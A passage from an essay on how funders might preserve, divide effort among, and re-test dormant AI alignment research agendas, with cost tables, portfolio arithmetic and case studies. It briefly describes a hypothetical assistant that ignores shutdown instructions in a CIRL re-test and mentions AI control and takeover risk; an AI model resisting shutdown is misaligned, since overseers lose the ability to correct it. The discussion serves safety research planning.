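| Written archive | The argument, the reason for stopping, failed attempts, data and final code | Three days, once: $3,600 | A competent newcomer could rebuild the method from the description |
| Code kept running | The ability to repeat the last experiment | 26 hours a year: $4,000 | Setting up the experiment is the hard part |
| Benchmark rerun on new models | A record of whether the binding constraint is easing | Four days a year: $5,000, plus model fees | The constraint is a model ability that a test can measure |
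| Named person who checks triggers | Some understanding of the agenda, and contact with former members | Two weeks a year: $12,000 | The constraint depends on outside changes, such as prices or threats |
| Student or fellowship project | Practical skill, and one more person who has it | $25,000 to $60,000 for three to six months | A former member still has time to teach |
| Small funded group | Judgement that people learn by working together | $500,000 to $900,000 a year for three people | The judgement takes years to acquire, and there are useful questions to work on now |

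The first four forms together cost about $45,000 over two years, plus model fees. If the full work would cost $2 million, a funder in the two-stage example could justify spending up to $480,000 on maintenance over the same period, or $120,000 if there is a 50% chance of being too late. Either amount would cover all four forms. A group of three would cost at least $1 million over two years, so it needs to produce research worth paying for in its own right.

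A written archive is becoming more useful because AI systems can rebuild some of what is missing. *Paper2Code* (2025) describes a system that writes code from machine learning papers, and reports that people could correct errors in the code fairly quickly. Only 19.5% of papers accepted at three major conferences in 2024 linked to code in their abstracts, though this count misses links elsewhere in the paper. AI systems can't recover failed attempts that nobody wrote down, so the archive should record those first.

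The team should save the code's whole software environment with it so that the code can still be run later. Muttakin and colleagues ran one 2015 project by recreating its 2012 operating system in a container, a package that contains a program and the software it needs. Every quarter, someone who didn't write the code should try to run it using only the instructions.

Rerunning a benchmark doesn't by itself preserve an understanding of it, since a script can score every new model for years after the last person who understood the test has left. The named person should therefore read some of the answers after each run and check that the test still measures the binding constraint.

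A student project is the way to pass on tacit knowledge that takes the fewest resources, but it only works if an experienced person supervises it closely. Otherwise, the student has to learn from the archive.

### A case where keeping the experts was cheaper

The US Navy faced the same choice on a much larger scale in 2007, when for the first time it had no new nuclear submarine to design. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007), a RAND Corporation report, compared two strategies for the shipyards, which could keep more designers than they currently needed or let them leave and rebuild the workforce for the next submarine.

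Keeping the designers and engineers was cheaper. Assuming design would start in 2014, the cheapest plan was for one shipyard to keep at least 800 of them and the other about 1,050, including people the yards needed anyway. Maintaining skills at one of the Navy's own design centres would cost another $30–35 million a year.

This result supports maintenance more strongly than a typical alignment case would, because the Navy planned to build another submarine. A funder with only a 30% chance of returning to an agenda would usually pay for expertise that goes unused.

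Schank and colleagues also worried about what the spare designers would do. The designers could improve the current submarine or design ones that nobody would build, but even doing both might not keep their skills sharp enough. The researchers preferred to start the next design in 2009 and spread it over 20 years instead of 15, which would give designers real work throughout and might cost less. An alignment group could also work slowly on a real open question, but it would risk finishing too late, just as the Navy worried about launching an outdated submarine.

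### Two groups that worked on less popular directions

The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague studies subjects such as agents made up of other agents. It also works on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence to AI systems without a sudden takeover.

In an online discussion in 2026, a member of ACS recalled the group's first retreat, in early 2023. The researchers had discussed why language models were weak agents, and saw that giving the models space to write out their thoughts and software to work through would help. These ideas seemed likely to make AI more capable, so the group didn't publish them and continued its theoretical work. The member thought that if ACS had pursued them, it might have grown and made its people richer or better known. Instead, the group had trouble keeping people and raising money between 2023 and 2025.

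ACS's funding has increased since 2026, and the member says it is growing reasonably fast. Another participant looked at past grants and put the total at around $2 million, mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more recently from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The member was using ACS to argue that people get almost no credit for harmful things they choose not to do, so the account isn't neutral. It also doesn't explain why funding increased. But a funder who had judged ACS only by its growth up to 2025 could have given up on it shortly before it recovered.

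AE Studio, a company of more than 160 programmers, designers and data scientists, pays for alignment research with profits from consulting. It had hoped that brain-computer interfaces would make people intelligent enough to help solve alignment. When that began to look too slow, it turned to what it calls "neglected approaches", a varied set of promising ideas that it thinks others have overlooked.

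A survey entry on the programme, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, estimates that the equivalent of 15 people work on it full-time. Its best-known idea is self-other overlap, which means training a model so that its internal activity when it reasons about itself resembles its activity when it reasons about others. The team hopes this will make the model less inclined to deceive people. They have published a paper on the idea and received an outside grant for the work. AE Studio's *AE and AI Alignment* lists other outputs, including a survey of alignment researchers, a tool for exploring the results, and a public panel on conscious AI.

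According to AE Studio, the researchers it surveyed thought current work didn't adequately cover the plausible approaches. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and people who agree with it may have been more likely to take part. The outputs show that consulting income can keep a programme going, but not that self-other overlap would work on a much more capable model.

According to the survey entry, AE Studio looks for methods that improve alignment and capabilities together. Developers have a reason to adopt such methods, but this criterion might also exclude an impact measure that makes a system safer but slightly less useful.

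### Funding calls for less popular directions

The largest recent funding call that clearly welcomes unusual ideas is the Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). In the first round, the institute and its partners awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. The maximum grant is £1 million. On its page on priority research areas, the institute said it expected to take applications again in summer 2026.

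*The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says the fund aims to expand the "scale and diversity of ideas and approaches". *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* says many of its alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate, but it also invites projects on problems it doesn't list. Researchers working on an unpopular agenda can therefore apply, though they still have to compete with those working on popular ones.

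The UK AI Security Institute's separate Challenge Fund may suit a dormant agenda better. The institute offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project and asks for research that wouldn't happen without the grant. Neither the institute nor Coefficient Giving seems to have reserved a fixed share of a funding call for less popular directions.

### When a small effort should close

A group can be too small to make progress. Kenna and Berche (2010), in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, used scores from a 2008 assessment of British university research. In their model, each person contributes their own work and benefits from talking to colleagues. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so two people form one pair and six form 15. In applied mathematics, research quality rose with group size up to about 12.5 people, after which adding colleagues made much less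 difference.

Kenna and Berche put the critical mass at half that size, or about 6 people, and warned that smaller groups are vulnerable to extinction. For physics, the figure is about 13. But they calculated these numbers from where a new researcher would add the most, not from how often small groups fail. Below critical mass, a newcomer adds less than they would to a large group. *Academic research groups* (2015), a later paper from the same line of work, says that no group is too small for high-quality research. One person could probably maintain a theoretical agenda, preferably inside a larger team with people to talk to. An experimental agenda is likely to need more people.

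Small groups can also drift towards questions that are easier to answer or fund, while keeping the agenda's old name. An experienced researcher who supervises two students on a dormant agenda has less time for students working on anything else, which may be a bigger loss to the field than the money spent on the two students' pay.

Careers tied to the agenda are another problem. The ACS member, talking about money and status, argued that people find justifications for whatever their incentives reward, and that intelligent people find cleverer ones.

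A funder can limit these problems with a fixed budget and a review date. For example, they could offer $150,000 for 18 months, with a review after 12. The funding would then end on schedule unless a reviewer with no stake in the agenda recommended renewal. The six months between the review and the end of funding matter because Tham and colleagues found that people start leaving when funding is even a month late.

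The Alignment Project has stricter terms. The UK AI Security Institute pays its grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. This limits spending on a stalled project, but a group without savings may struggle to pay its staff while it waits. The institute will consider one advance payment in exceptional cases.

The reviewer should recommend closing the effort if any of these is true:

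- A newcomer can't repeat the last experiment using the group's files, and the group failed the same test at its previous review.
- The group has changed its goal without writing down why success would still make AI safer.
- Its members can't name a result that would make them stop.
- The agenda has been absorbed, so other people already maintain the skills it needs.
- A cheaper form of maintenance would preserve nearly as much.

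A lack of breakthroughs isn't a reason to close the small effort, because its purpose is to keep the agenda possible to restart. If it does close, the last month of funding should pay for a written archive, while the people who know what belongs in it are still there.

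## Dividing resources between favoured and disfavoured directions

A funder using the cheaper forms of maintenance could keep five dormant agendas ready to restart for less than the cost of one full-time researcher. Restarting even one is a much larger commitment, because it takes people who could be working on something their colleagues find more promising.

### Why a field might spread its people out

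Nobody knows what the first very powerful AI systems will look like, so every safety agenda rests on guesses about them. Krakovna (2017) recommends spreading research across those guesses in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. Some researchers assume that future systems will resemble current ones, which favours experiments on current models, while others don't make that assumption, which favours theory. Researchers also disagree about whether to define a concept such as "harm" directly or have a system learn it from people, and about whether a safe system would be one unified agent or many separately trained parts.

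Krakovna considers a line of work worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Her example is MIRI, whose research was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. This test doesn't justify supporting every unpopular agenda, since two that share all their assumptions add little more than one. She also suggests that funders could filter proposals for quality and then choose among those that pass by lottery, which would reduce the influence of the funders' own preferences.

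The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the argument a mathematical form in his 1990 paper *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. He imagines scientists choosing between two methods for finding the structure of an important molecule. If each picks the method more likely to succeed, they all pick the same one, even when the last few people to join add almost nothing to its chance of success. The community would do better to move those people to the other method. Kitcher also argued that ambition can help, because a scientist who wants credit for the discovery may prefer a less promising method with fewer rivals.

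Kitcher assumes that scientists know each method's odds of success, while Kevin Zollman's 2010 paper *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* models scientists who have to learn them. In his simulations, each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better and learns from their own results and those of their contacts. When everyone sees everyone's results, the community agrees sooner but is more likely to settle on the worse method. A run of bad luck can make everyone drop the better method at once, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake.

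Suppose everyone knows that an old method works 50% of the time, but nobody knows that a new one works 55% of the time. Two groups each try the new method ten times. If they pool their results and drop the method when fewer than half of the 20 trials succeed, they will drop it about 25% of the time. If each group judges only by its own ten trials, both will drop it only about 7% of the time.

Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. Some early researchers suspected bacteria, but a large study in 1954 found none in the stomach, and most people gave up on the idea. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it, and bacteria turned out to cause a large share of ulcers.

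Disagreement can last too long, as it did in Zollman's simulations when scientists had both few contacts and stubborn initial beliefs. In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that limiting contact helps mainly when the problem is hard, for instance because the methods are nearly equally good and data are scarce. Alignment is probably such a problem, since most agendas have had very few clear tests.

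Disfavoured directions can also come back into favour. One essay arguing for diversification criticises safety researchers for putting far too much of their effort into reinforcement learning while the rest of the field made progress elsewhere in deep learning. Reinforcement learning has since become central to training language models, so safety researchers would have had to return to it if they had dropped it entirely.

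For a funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe, spreading researchers across several directions is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success. The common comparison to an investor's portfolio can be misleading, because an investor accepts a lower expected return in exchange for smaller swings, which are of no use to this funder.

### How to split 100 researchers

Whether a disfavoured direction should get any researchers depends mostly on how quickly extra people stop being useful. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches. There is a 50% chance that only the favourite can work, a 5% chance that only the other one can, and a 45% chance that neither can. If *n* people work on an approach that can work, they succeed with probability 1 − exp(−n/20). That gives 20 people a 63% chance, 40 people 86%, and 100 people 99%.

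With *n* people on the favourite and the rest on the other approach, the total chance of success is

0.5 × (1 − exp(−n/20)) + 0.05 × (1 − exp(−(100 − n)/20))

If everyone works on the favourite, this is 49.7%. It is highest when moving one more person in either direction would make no difference, which means that

0.5 × exp(−n/20) = 0.05 × exp(−(100 − n)/20)

The solution is n = 50 + 10 × ln 10, or about 73 people on the favourite. The other 27 work on an approach with a tenth of the favourite's chance of success, and the total chance of success rises to 52.4%.

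If the 20 becomes 200, even 100 people have only a 39% chance of succeeding with an approach that can work. Each extra person on the favourite is almost as useful as the one before, so all 100 should work on it. The 73–27 split would lower the chance of success from 19.7% to 15.9%.

| Number in the formula | Best split | Success with that split | Success with everyone on the favourite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
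| 10 | 62–38 | 54.8% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 73–27 | 52.4% | 49.7% |
| 30 | 85–15 | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| 40 | 96–4 | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 200 | 100–0 | 19.7% | 19.7% |

Once the number is above about 43, nobody should work on the other approach.

When returns do diminish quickly, the split is a fairly safe choice even if the 5% is wrong. With the original 20 in the formula, putting 27 people on a hopeless approach lowers the chance of success by only about 1 percentage point. If the approach has a 20% chance, the same 27 people raise the overall chance of success by about 14 points.

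Researchers who wanted credit for a success wouldn't choose this split on their own. Suppose the credit goes to one random member of the successful team. If all 100 people work on the favoured approach, each has about a 0.50% chance of getting the credit, while the first person to switch would have about a 0.24% chance. Nobody would switch, although the field would gain if 27 people did. The other approach would need about a 10% chance of working before anyone would switch to it, so below that a funder has to pay people to work on it.

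### Finding one method or combining several

The example assumes that a single approach will be enough on its own. According to *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* (Nardo, 2022), most researchers support diversification because they can't tell in advance which agenda will produce the one method that works. Nardo asks what to do if no single method is enough and people have to combine many partial ones, which Nardo calls hodge-podge alignment.

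One of Nardo's combinations uses four methods, two of them from agendas researchers have called abandoned. The AI system runs on an isolated computer and can only send short text messages. A quantilizer chooses each message from the top 1%, as ranked by a score that includes an impact penalty. People also inspect a simplified version of the system's neural network. Nardo suspects this system would be safer than one using any of the four methods alone, but leaves open whether the extra safety would justify the loss of ability.

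The test for reopening a dormant agenda depends on whether a funder wants a single method or a combination. If the funder wants a single method, impact measures deserve a second look only if they might be sufficient on their own. In a combination, they only have to catch some failures that the other layers miss, but they also have to be compatible with those layers. Nardo proposes listing each method's inputs and outputs. An impact penalty takes a reward function and returns a modified one, while a quantilizer takes a ranking of actions and returns one action. A line like this would be easy to add to the one-page record of a dormant agenda.

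Layers help most when they fail in different cases. Five layers that each stop half of all disasters would together stop about 97% if they failed independently, but only 50% if they always failed together. John Wentworth commented on the essay that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same cases, for roughly the same reasons.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, objected that layers protect a system that already works. Nobody would design a working fusion reactor by combining the features of twenty designs that don't work. This is a strong objection to a combination that is supposed to make a misaligned system aligned, but it matters less if the aim is to limit the damage from a system that usually behaves well. A third commenter, Vaniver, preferred the phrase "defense in depth", which means not trusting any one defence enough to do without the others.

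### When concentration is better

In the formula, the first person on an approach has the largest effect, but people who work alone often get very little done. If each approach needs ten people before it makes any progress, and only those beyond the first ten count, the best split is still 73–27, but it raises the chance of success only from 49.4% to 50.7%. If each approach needs 16 people or more, everyone should work on the favourite. Kenna and Berche estimated a lower critical mass, about 6 to 13 people depending on the subject. A field with 27 people to spare should therefore probably put them into two or three groups instead of spreading them over ten agendas.

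Short timelines also favour concentration. If very powerful AI arrives in half the expected time, each person gets about half as much done, which has the same effect as changing the 20 in the formula to 40. At that level, splitting the field gains almost nothing. But if AI research agents double what each person gets done, the number returns to 20. So far, a doubling seems plausible for work that a benchmark can score, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, but much less so for work that needs research judgement. A deadline also counts against slow agendas, including some favoured ones.

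Senior researchers may be scarcer than money. If ten people can each lead a team of ten, assigning three leaders to the disfavoured approach still gives a 52.4% chance of success. Even if there are only two leaders, with 50 people each, assigning one to each approach gives a 50.5% chance, slightly better than assigning both to the favoured approach.

This assumes that a leader is equally good at either approach. In a discussion of diversification, one researcher said they were much more productive in interpretability than in anything else they had tried. Moving someone like that to agent foundations would probably waste their time. But funding theory work by someone who would be mediocre at interpretability takes little away from the favoured direction. A funder should look for people who already want to work on the unpopular agenda.

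Correlated failure is a bigger problem. The example generously assumes that the second approach can work only when the favourite can't. If it could work only when the favourite could too, the best split would be 100–0 again, because the second approach would never help in cases where the favourite can't work.

Krakovna's advice to vary the assumptions helps here, as do records of why work stopped. A funder can compare two agendas' binding constraints and check whether one fact about the world would defeat both. For example, impact measures and quantilizers use different mathematics, but both get weaker when harm builds up over many small steps or is spread across many agents. A funder who supports both in case one fails may therefore have less protection than they expect.

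Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, makes a more general argument against pursuing doubtful ideas. Worley argues that wrongly rejecting a good alignment scheme delays safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do), while wrongly accepting a bad one could cause a catastrophe. On this argument, alignment researchers should prefer missing a good programme to pursuing a bad one.

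The argument's term "false positive" covers two different mistakes. In the abstract, it means a research programme that people pursue but that unexpectedly fails. In the introduction, it means a scheme that people believe will work when it won't. The first mistake wastes time and money, but only the second can cause a catastrophe, and only if someone relies on the scheme when building a powerful system. It therefore makes sense to give researchers fairly wide freedom in what they study, while being strict about which schemes developers may rely on.

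Worley also assumes that missing a good scheme only causes a delay, which is true only if developers wait until they have one. If they go ahead anyway, missing it could be just as bad as trusting the wrong one.

Worley is right, though, that trying more unlikely ideas produces more false positives. Suppose a test wrongly passes one bad method in 20. If researchers try 20 bad methods, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Requiring methods to pass a second, independent test of the same quality lowers this to about 5%, so a field that explores widely also needs to do more checking.

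### Where people work now

The 2025 survey gives a rough picture of how the field divides its effort. The table adds up the outputs from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025 that Arb Research lists under each agenda, leaving out the separate entries for companies. Some outputs may appear under more than one agenda.

| Group of agendas | Outputs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing and shaping behaviour without looking inside the model | 222 | 29% |
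| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations of abilities and misbehaviour | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems with many AIs, or people with conflicting values | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Designs meant to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

The first three groups account for nearly four-fifths of the outputs. Assistance games and mild optimisation, both in the first group, together account for only nine of its 222 outputs.

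The number of outputs from a research agenda is a poor measure of how many people work on it. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by optimising what it produces. Yet its two entries for doing this by changing the model's weights list only 18 outputs in total, probably because much of the work goes into products. The review also estimates that three people work on the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents, and lists six outputs for it.

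The staff estimates are loose as well. The survey now gives 10 to 50 people for mild optimisation, compared with two in 2023, but it lists too few outputs to safely conclude that the agenda has grown at least fivefold. Arb Research also says the survey mostly captures work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about. The table therefore probably understates early and unusual work, which is the kind a portfolio is supposed to protect.

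Estimates of the field's total size don't agree either. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. One reader thought the count was probably far too low because it left out dozens of organisations. The count must also use a different definition from the survey's, because otherwise iterative alignment alone would make up most of the field.

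By Krakovna's standard, the spread is better than the table suggests. The survey labels many agendas by the level of alignment difficulty they are aimed at. Excluding evaluations, agendas aimed at average difficulty have roughly 200 outputs in total, while those aimed at pessimistic and worst-case difficulty have roughly 140 per level. But more than a third of the worst-case outputs come from two agendas: reverse engineering of neural networks, and AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely from a system that may be working against its developers.

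An agenda may also stay popular after the evidence for it weakens. Sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, has 44 outputs in the survey, more than any other agenda except evaluations. The same survey lists negative results that year for the area's main tool, from a Google DeepMind team that was giving such research lower priority. Other researchers may still be right to continue, but if they are doing so mainly because others are, some of those 50 to 100 people could probably contribute more elsewhere.

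### Ngo and Marks on pragmatic and foundational work

In 2026, Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, published a criticism of what he calls pragmatic alignment. People who work this way, often at AI companies, justify projects by their expected practical effects and almost never call out those who misuse such justifications. He argues that this has blurred the line between making AI safe and making it more capable. One of his examples is training language models on people's judgements of their answers, a method that alignment researchers did much to develop and that helped make chatbots a commercial success. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, which seems to belong to the same series, warns that automating alignment research may repeat the mistake.

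Ngo wants more foundational research, by which he means trying to understand how AI systems work and to explain surprising results. Sam Marks, who leads the scalable oversight team at Anthropic, replied that he and Ngo had "extremely different views" about how to build a scientific foundation. Marks understood Ngo to be recommending that researchers limit which questions they may ask and pass over simple approaches. He thought both would hold science back.

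Ngo denied wanting such limits. He complained that engineers mainly ask whether something will work soon. He praised several recent lines of work, including research on grokking, in which a model suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. His distinction therefore differs from the one between popular and unpopular agendas, and a funder who agrees with him could still support some popular ones.

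Marks then sketched a plan in which people align AI systems one generation at a time. One condition is that no generation takes over. Ngo answered that nobody has a reliable signal of how close a system is to taking over, so people could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. Marks agreed that it is important to distinguish safety work that helped from good luck.

In the example of the 100 researchers, much of this disagreement is about the favourite's 50% chance. If Ngo is right, good behaviour by current models is weak evidence that today's methods will work on much more capable ones. If the favourite's chance were 20%, the best split would be 64–36. The example assumes that an extra researcher never does harm, so it can't account for Ngo's other complaint, that some alignment work speeds up the race to build powerful AI.

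Both men have a stake in the answer. Marks described himself as a central example of the people Ngo wants to persuade to move on. Ngo said people should be more sceptical of his advice because he already has money and prestige from working at OpenAI.

Another participant gave a separate reason to move independent money away from the favoured directions. AI companies already have reasons to solve legible problems, meaning those that managers, customers and politicians can see. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, they will work on such problems anyway, with concrete examples to study. Solving these problems a little earlier may not help much, whereas the harder, less visible ones need years of thought beforehand. The participant accepted that much of this thinking could turn out to be useless, but thought that even learning which approaches fail would be valuable. Someone else pointed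 out that a company that can't align a model can't deploy it, which also suggests that companies will pay for much alignment work themselves.

If companies already have 100 people on the favourite and nobody is on the other approach, then with the original 20 in the formula, an independent funder's first researcher adds about 15 times as much by joining the other approach. With 200 instead of 20, the same researcher adds about six times as much by joining the favourite.

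The argument has two other limits. A company may stop working on a problem once customers stop noticing it, which could be well before it is solved. Also, companies wouldn't necessarily ignore the problem that a dormant agenda addresses. Impact measures, for example, have a clear formula and published experiments, and after the Hugging Face incident the harm they target is easy to see.

A funder can't look up the right number for the formula, but can ask the leaders of a popular agenda what they would do with ten more people. If the leaders would try more variations on methods that other teams are already testing, the next grant should probably go to a disfavoured direction. If they describe an important project that has been waiting a year for staff, the popular agenda probably still needs the money.

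## Testing an agenda again before committing to it

A funder considering a re-test needs a rough idea of how often set-aside ideas turn out to work. Nobody seems to have measured this for alignment agendas, so the estimate has to come from other fields.

### How often set-aside ideas come back

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, searched the citation histories of 22.4 million papers for ones that scientists ignored for years and then suddenly began to cite. Their score compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line from its citation count in its first year to the count in its peak year. For each year, they divide the shortfall below the line by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), then add up the results. A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the next scores 90, which puts it in the top 1%.

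The scores vary continuously, so no natural cutoff separates revived papers from ordinary ones. The share of ignored papers that count as revived therefore depends on how long a paper must have been ignored and how large its revival must be.

A burst of citations also doesn't prove that the original idea was right. A 1977 paper by Wayne Zachary on conflict in small groups became important about 30 years later because network scientists used its data to test their own methods. In about 80% of the 1,000 most extreme cases of such delayed recognition, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines, so whoever watches an agenda's triggers should also look outside alignment.

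Van Raan (2015) reports in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* that when a paper gets almost no citations, its chance of later being cited often falls rapidly with time. The length of time matters less for papers that still get a few citations. This might be an argument for keeping a small amount of work going on a dormant agenda, or it might just mean that better ideas always attract a little attention.

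Neural networks are probably the revival AI researchers know best. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that most of the necessary algorithms existed decades before the field took them seriously, and that unsuitable chips explain much of the delay, because ordinary processors were bad at the matrix multiplication that large networks need. In the 2000s, researchers began using graphics chips made for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

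In the early 1980s, researchers pointed out the need for highly parallel hardware, so someone could have written a good reopening trigger about twenty years before it fired. A re-test in 1995 would have failed, and the right response would have been to leave the trigger in place.

Hooker admits it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for matrix multiplication. They might succeed on a more suitable chip, or they might be a worse idea.

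Trials of shelved drugs give something closer to a success rate. *A public–private collaboration model for clinical innovation* (Wegner, Mount and Colvis, 2022) reviews ten years of a US government programme that paid academics to try drug companies' unused compounds on new diseases. The programme funded 16 projects. Four stopped because the drug didn't work in animals, and 11 reached trials in people. By March 2022, one was going on to phase III, the large trials that usually come before approval, and two were still active. The programme's success rate in phase II, the stage at which most drugs fail, was no better than usual.

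One in 16 is about 6%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 28%. *Current Status of COVID-19 Therapies and Drug Repositioning Applications* gives success rates from 9% to 67% for repurposed drugs, depending on how close the new use is to the old one, compared with about 10% for new molecules. An agenda that returns to its original problem may likewise have better odds than one adapted to a new threat model.

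### Why famous revivals overstate the odds

People remember the ideas that came back. Ke and colleagues left out about 12.8 million papers in the database they used that had no recorded citations. Likewise, many people know the story of neural networks, but there is no list of the ideas from the same decades that better hardware didn't help.

Even the 6% comes from a heavily filtered group. A team at one large company reviewed more than 450 compounds and found only 22 that suited the programme. The programme chose nine projects from about 160 applicants for its first round of grants, according to BioCentury's *NCATS's nine lives* (2013). A funder who picked dormant agendas at random should expect to do worse.

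Supporters of an approach also tend to report its best figures. Azvolinsky's *Repurposing Existing Drugs for New Indications* describes a charity whose chief executive counted four useful results from ten repurposing projects, but found that none of its 190 new-drug projects was directly helping patients. Ten projects are too few to tell much about the success rate, since the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 69%. A study with a larger dataset found that repurposing had a low overall success rate, especially for drugs moved to a new disease area. One of its co-authors told Cambridge Judge Business School that the team wanted to look beyond the "handful of success stories".

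The number of studies a scheme produces is also a poor measure of its success. Hayes and Nutt (2019), in *Compound asset sharing initiatives between pharmaceutical companies, funding bodies, and academia*, counted 13 clinical studies from one British funder and 31 from an AstraZeneca scheme. They called this "amazing productivity", though they said it was too early to tell whether any of the studies would lead to a treatment. Their most promising example was saracatinib, a cancer drug in trials for Alzheimer's disease. Three years later, Wegner and colleagues reported that the project had struggled to reach the intended dose in the brain. They still listed it as a success because it produced long-term safety data and a better way to measure results.

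If an alignment agenda's trigger has fired and its record lists a plausible binding constraint, 10% is a reasonable starting guess. Because it is only a guess, a funder should check whether the decision would change at 5%.

### Running the re-test

The team should first reproduce the original failure. For CIRL, it would build a small example of the failure Carey described, in which an assistant with an old planning algorithm ignores a shutdown instruction because the person's true goal is missing from its list of possible goals. The team would then run the same example under today's conditions. If the failure doesn't appear even with the old algorithm, the recorded constraint may be wrong, and success under today's conditions would prove little.

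A new test also has to check that the method is operating. When Pfizer reviewed its phase II failures, it found that too many of the trials had no adequate evidence that the drug had acted on its target, so, as Wegner and colleagues explain, the company couldn't tell whether it had tested its hypotheses. In the CIRL example, the team should confirm that the assistant changes its beliefs about the goal in response to the person's actions. If it ignores the person throughout, its failure is no evidence against CIRL.

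Next, the team changes one thing at a time. Suppose the planner is faster than before and a language model now writes the list of possible goals. These invented results show how many of 100 shutdown instructions the assistant obeys.

| | Old planner | New planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List written by hand | 40 | 45 |
| List written by a language model | 85 | 90 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the list, so money for faster planning would be wasted. A team that tried only the old and new combinations would see a rise from 40 to 90 and might credit the planner.

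Sometimes the method works only with both changes. Hooker makes a similar point about breakthroughs in computing, which can fail if any one of several things is missing. So it makes sense to test all the changes together early on. If the combination works, the team can put the old parts back one by one to see which changes matter.

Researchers should compare the dormant method with today's favoured method on equal budgets, including the hours people spend adjusting each one. In this case, the favoured method might be training a language model with ordinary feedback to obey shutdown instructions. If the dormant method is only meant to add a layer of protection, researchers should compare the favoured method plus that layer with the favoured method after the same money has been spent on improving it.

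Comparing methods at equal cost somewhat favours the currently dominant one, because today's chips and software suit it. Capsule networks would lose such a comparison for this reason alone. The team should also report a measure that depends less on the tools, such as how many examples or model calls each method needs. If the dormant method does better on that measure but worse at equal cost, its binding constraint is now the tools, and the team should record this.

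Before the first run, the team writes down the pass mark, the number of cases and the budget, and gives a dated copy to someone outside the team. The pass mark proposed in the CIRL record was at least 95 obeyed instructions out of 100, so the method in the table fails at 90, even if the improvement looks encouraging.

The number of cases matters because small tests often end inconclusively. Hayes and Nutt note that academic trials of shelved drugs tended to be small and often found trends instead of statistically significant effects. Suppose a workable method would succeed in 60% of cases and an unworkable one in 40%, and a method passes if it succeeds in more than half of the cases tested. With 10 cases, 63% of workable methods pass, but so do 17% of unworkable ones. With 40 cases, 87% of workable methods pass and 7% of unworkable ones do.

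Finally, someone with no stake in the agenda judges the result, preferably without knowing which method produced which output. This seems rare in alignment. In Navaie's pilot check, none of the ten papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie proposes at least one independent, hostile replication of every major safety claim. Under the same proposal's scoring rules, assessors give the lower of two scores unless there is explicit evidence for the higher one. A judge could use a similar rule and count an unclear result as a failure.

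People who used to work on the agenda should still help set up the test, because a newcomer could easily make a sound method fail by running it badly. Hayes and Nutt heard from all the drug-sharing schemes that expertise from the original company was a key to success.

### What a pass or a failure tells the funder

Suppose 70% of workable agendas would pass the re-test, but so would 10% of unworkable ones. If an agenda has a 10% chance of being workable before the re-test, then about 10 out of 100 such agendas are workable. Seven of those would pass, along with nine of the 90 unworkable ones, so an agenda that passes has a 7 in 16 chance of being workable, or about 44%.

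If the 16 agendas that passed take a second, independent test of the same quality, about 4.9 of the seven workable ones pass again, and so do about 0.9 of the nine unworkable ones. An agenda that passes both tests therefore has an 84% chance of being workable. One that fails its first test has a 3.6% chance, because three of the 84 that fail are workable.

The calculation is quicker with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.1 = 7, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3/0.9 = 1/3.

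| Starting chance | After one failure | After one pass | After a pass and a failure | After two passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.7% | 13% | 5% | 50% |
| 5% | 1.7% | 27% | 11% | 72% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 44% | 21% | 84% |
| 30% | 13% | 75% | 50% | 95% |

It is hard to make two tests independent. If two teams use the same flawed benchmark, an unworkable method that exploits the flaw will pass both times. Suppose half the undeserved passes come from a fault that both tests share. Two passes then raise the chance that the method works from 10% to only about 51%. The repeat test should therefore use a different team and different tasks, and preferably a different model.

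A failed test shows only that the agenda doesn't work under current conditions. If the agenda stalled because models were too weak, and the test shows they still are, it becomes dormant again with a revised trigger for reopening it, and recording it as refuted would be a mistake.

### How much money each result should release

In the two-stage example with full work costing $2 million, a workable agenda would succeed 40% of the time, and success would be worth $12 million. Full work on a workable agenda is therefore worth $4.8 million on average, so the funder breaks even if the chance that the agenda is workable is 2/4.8, or about 42%.

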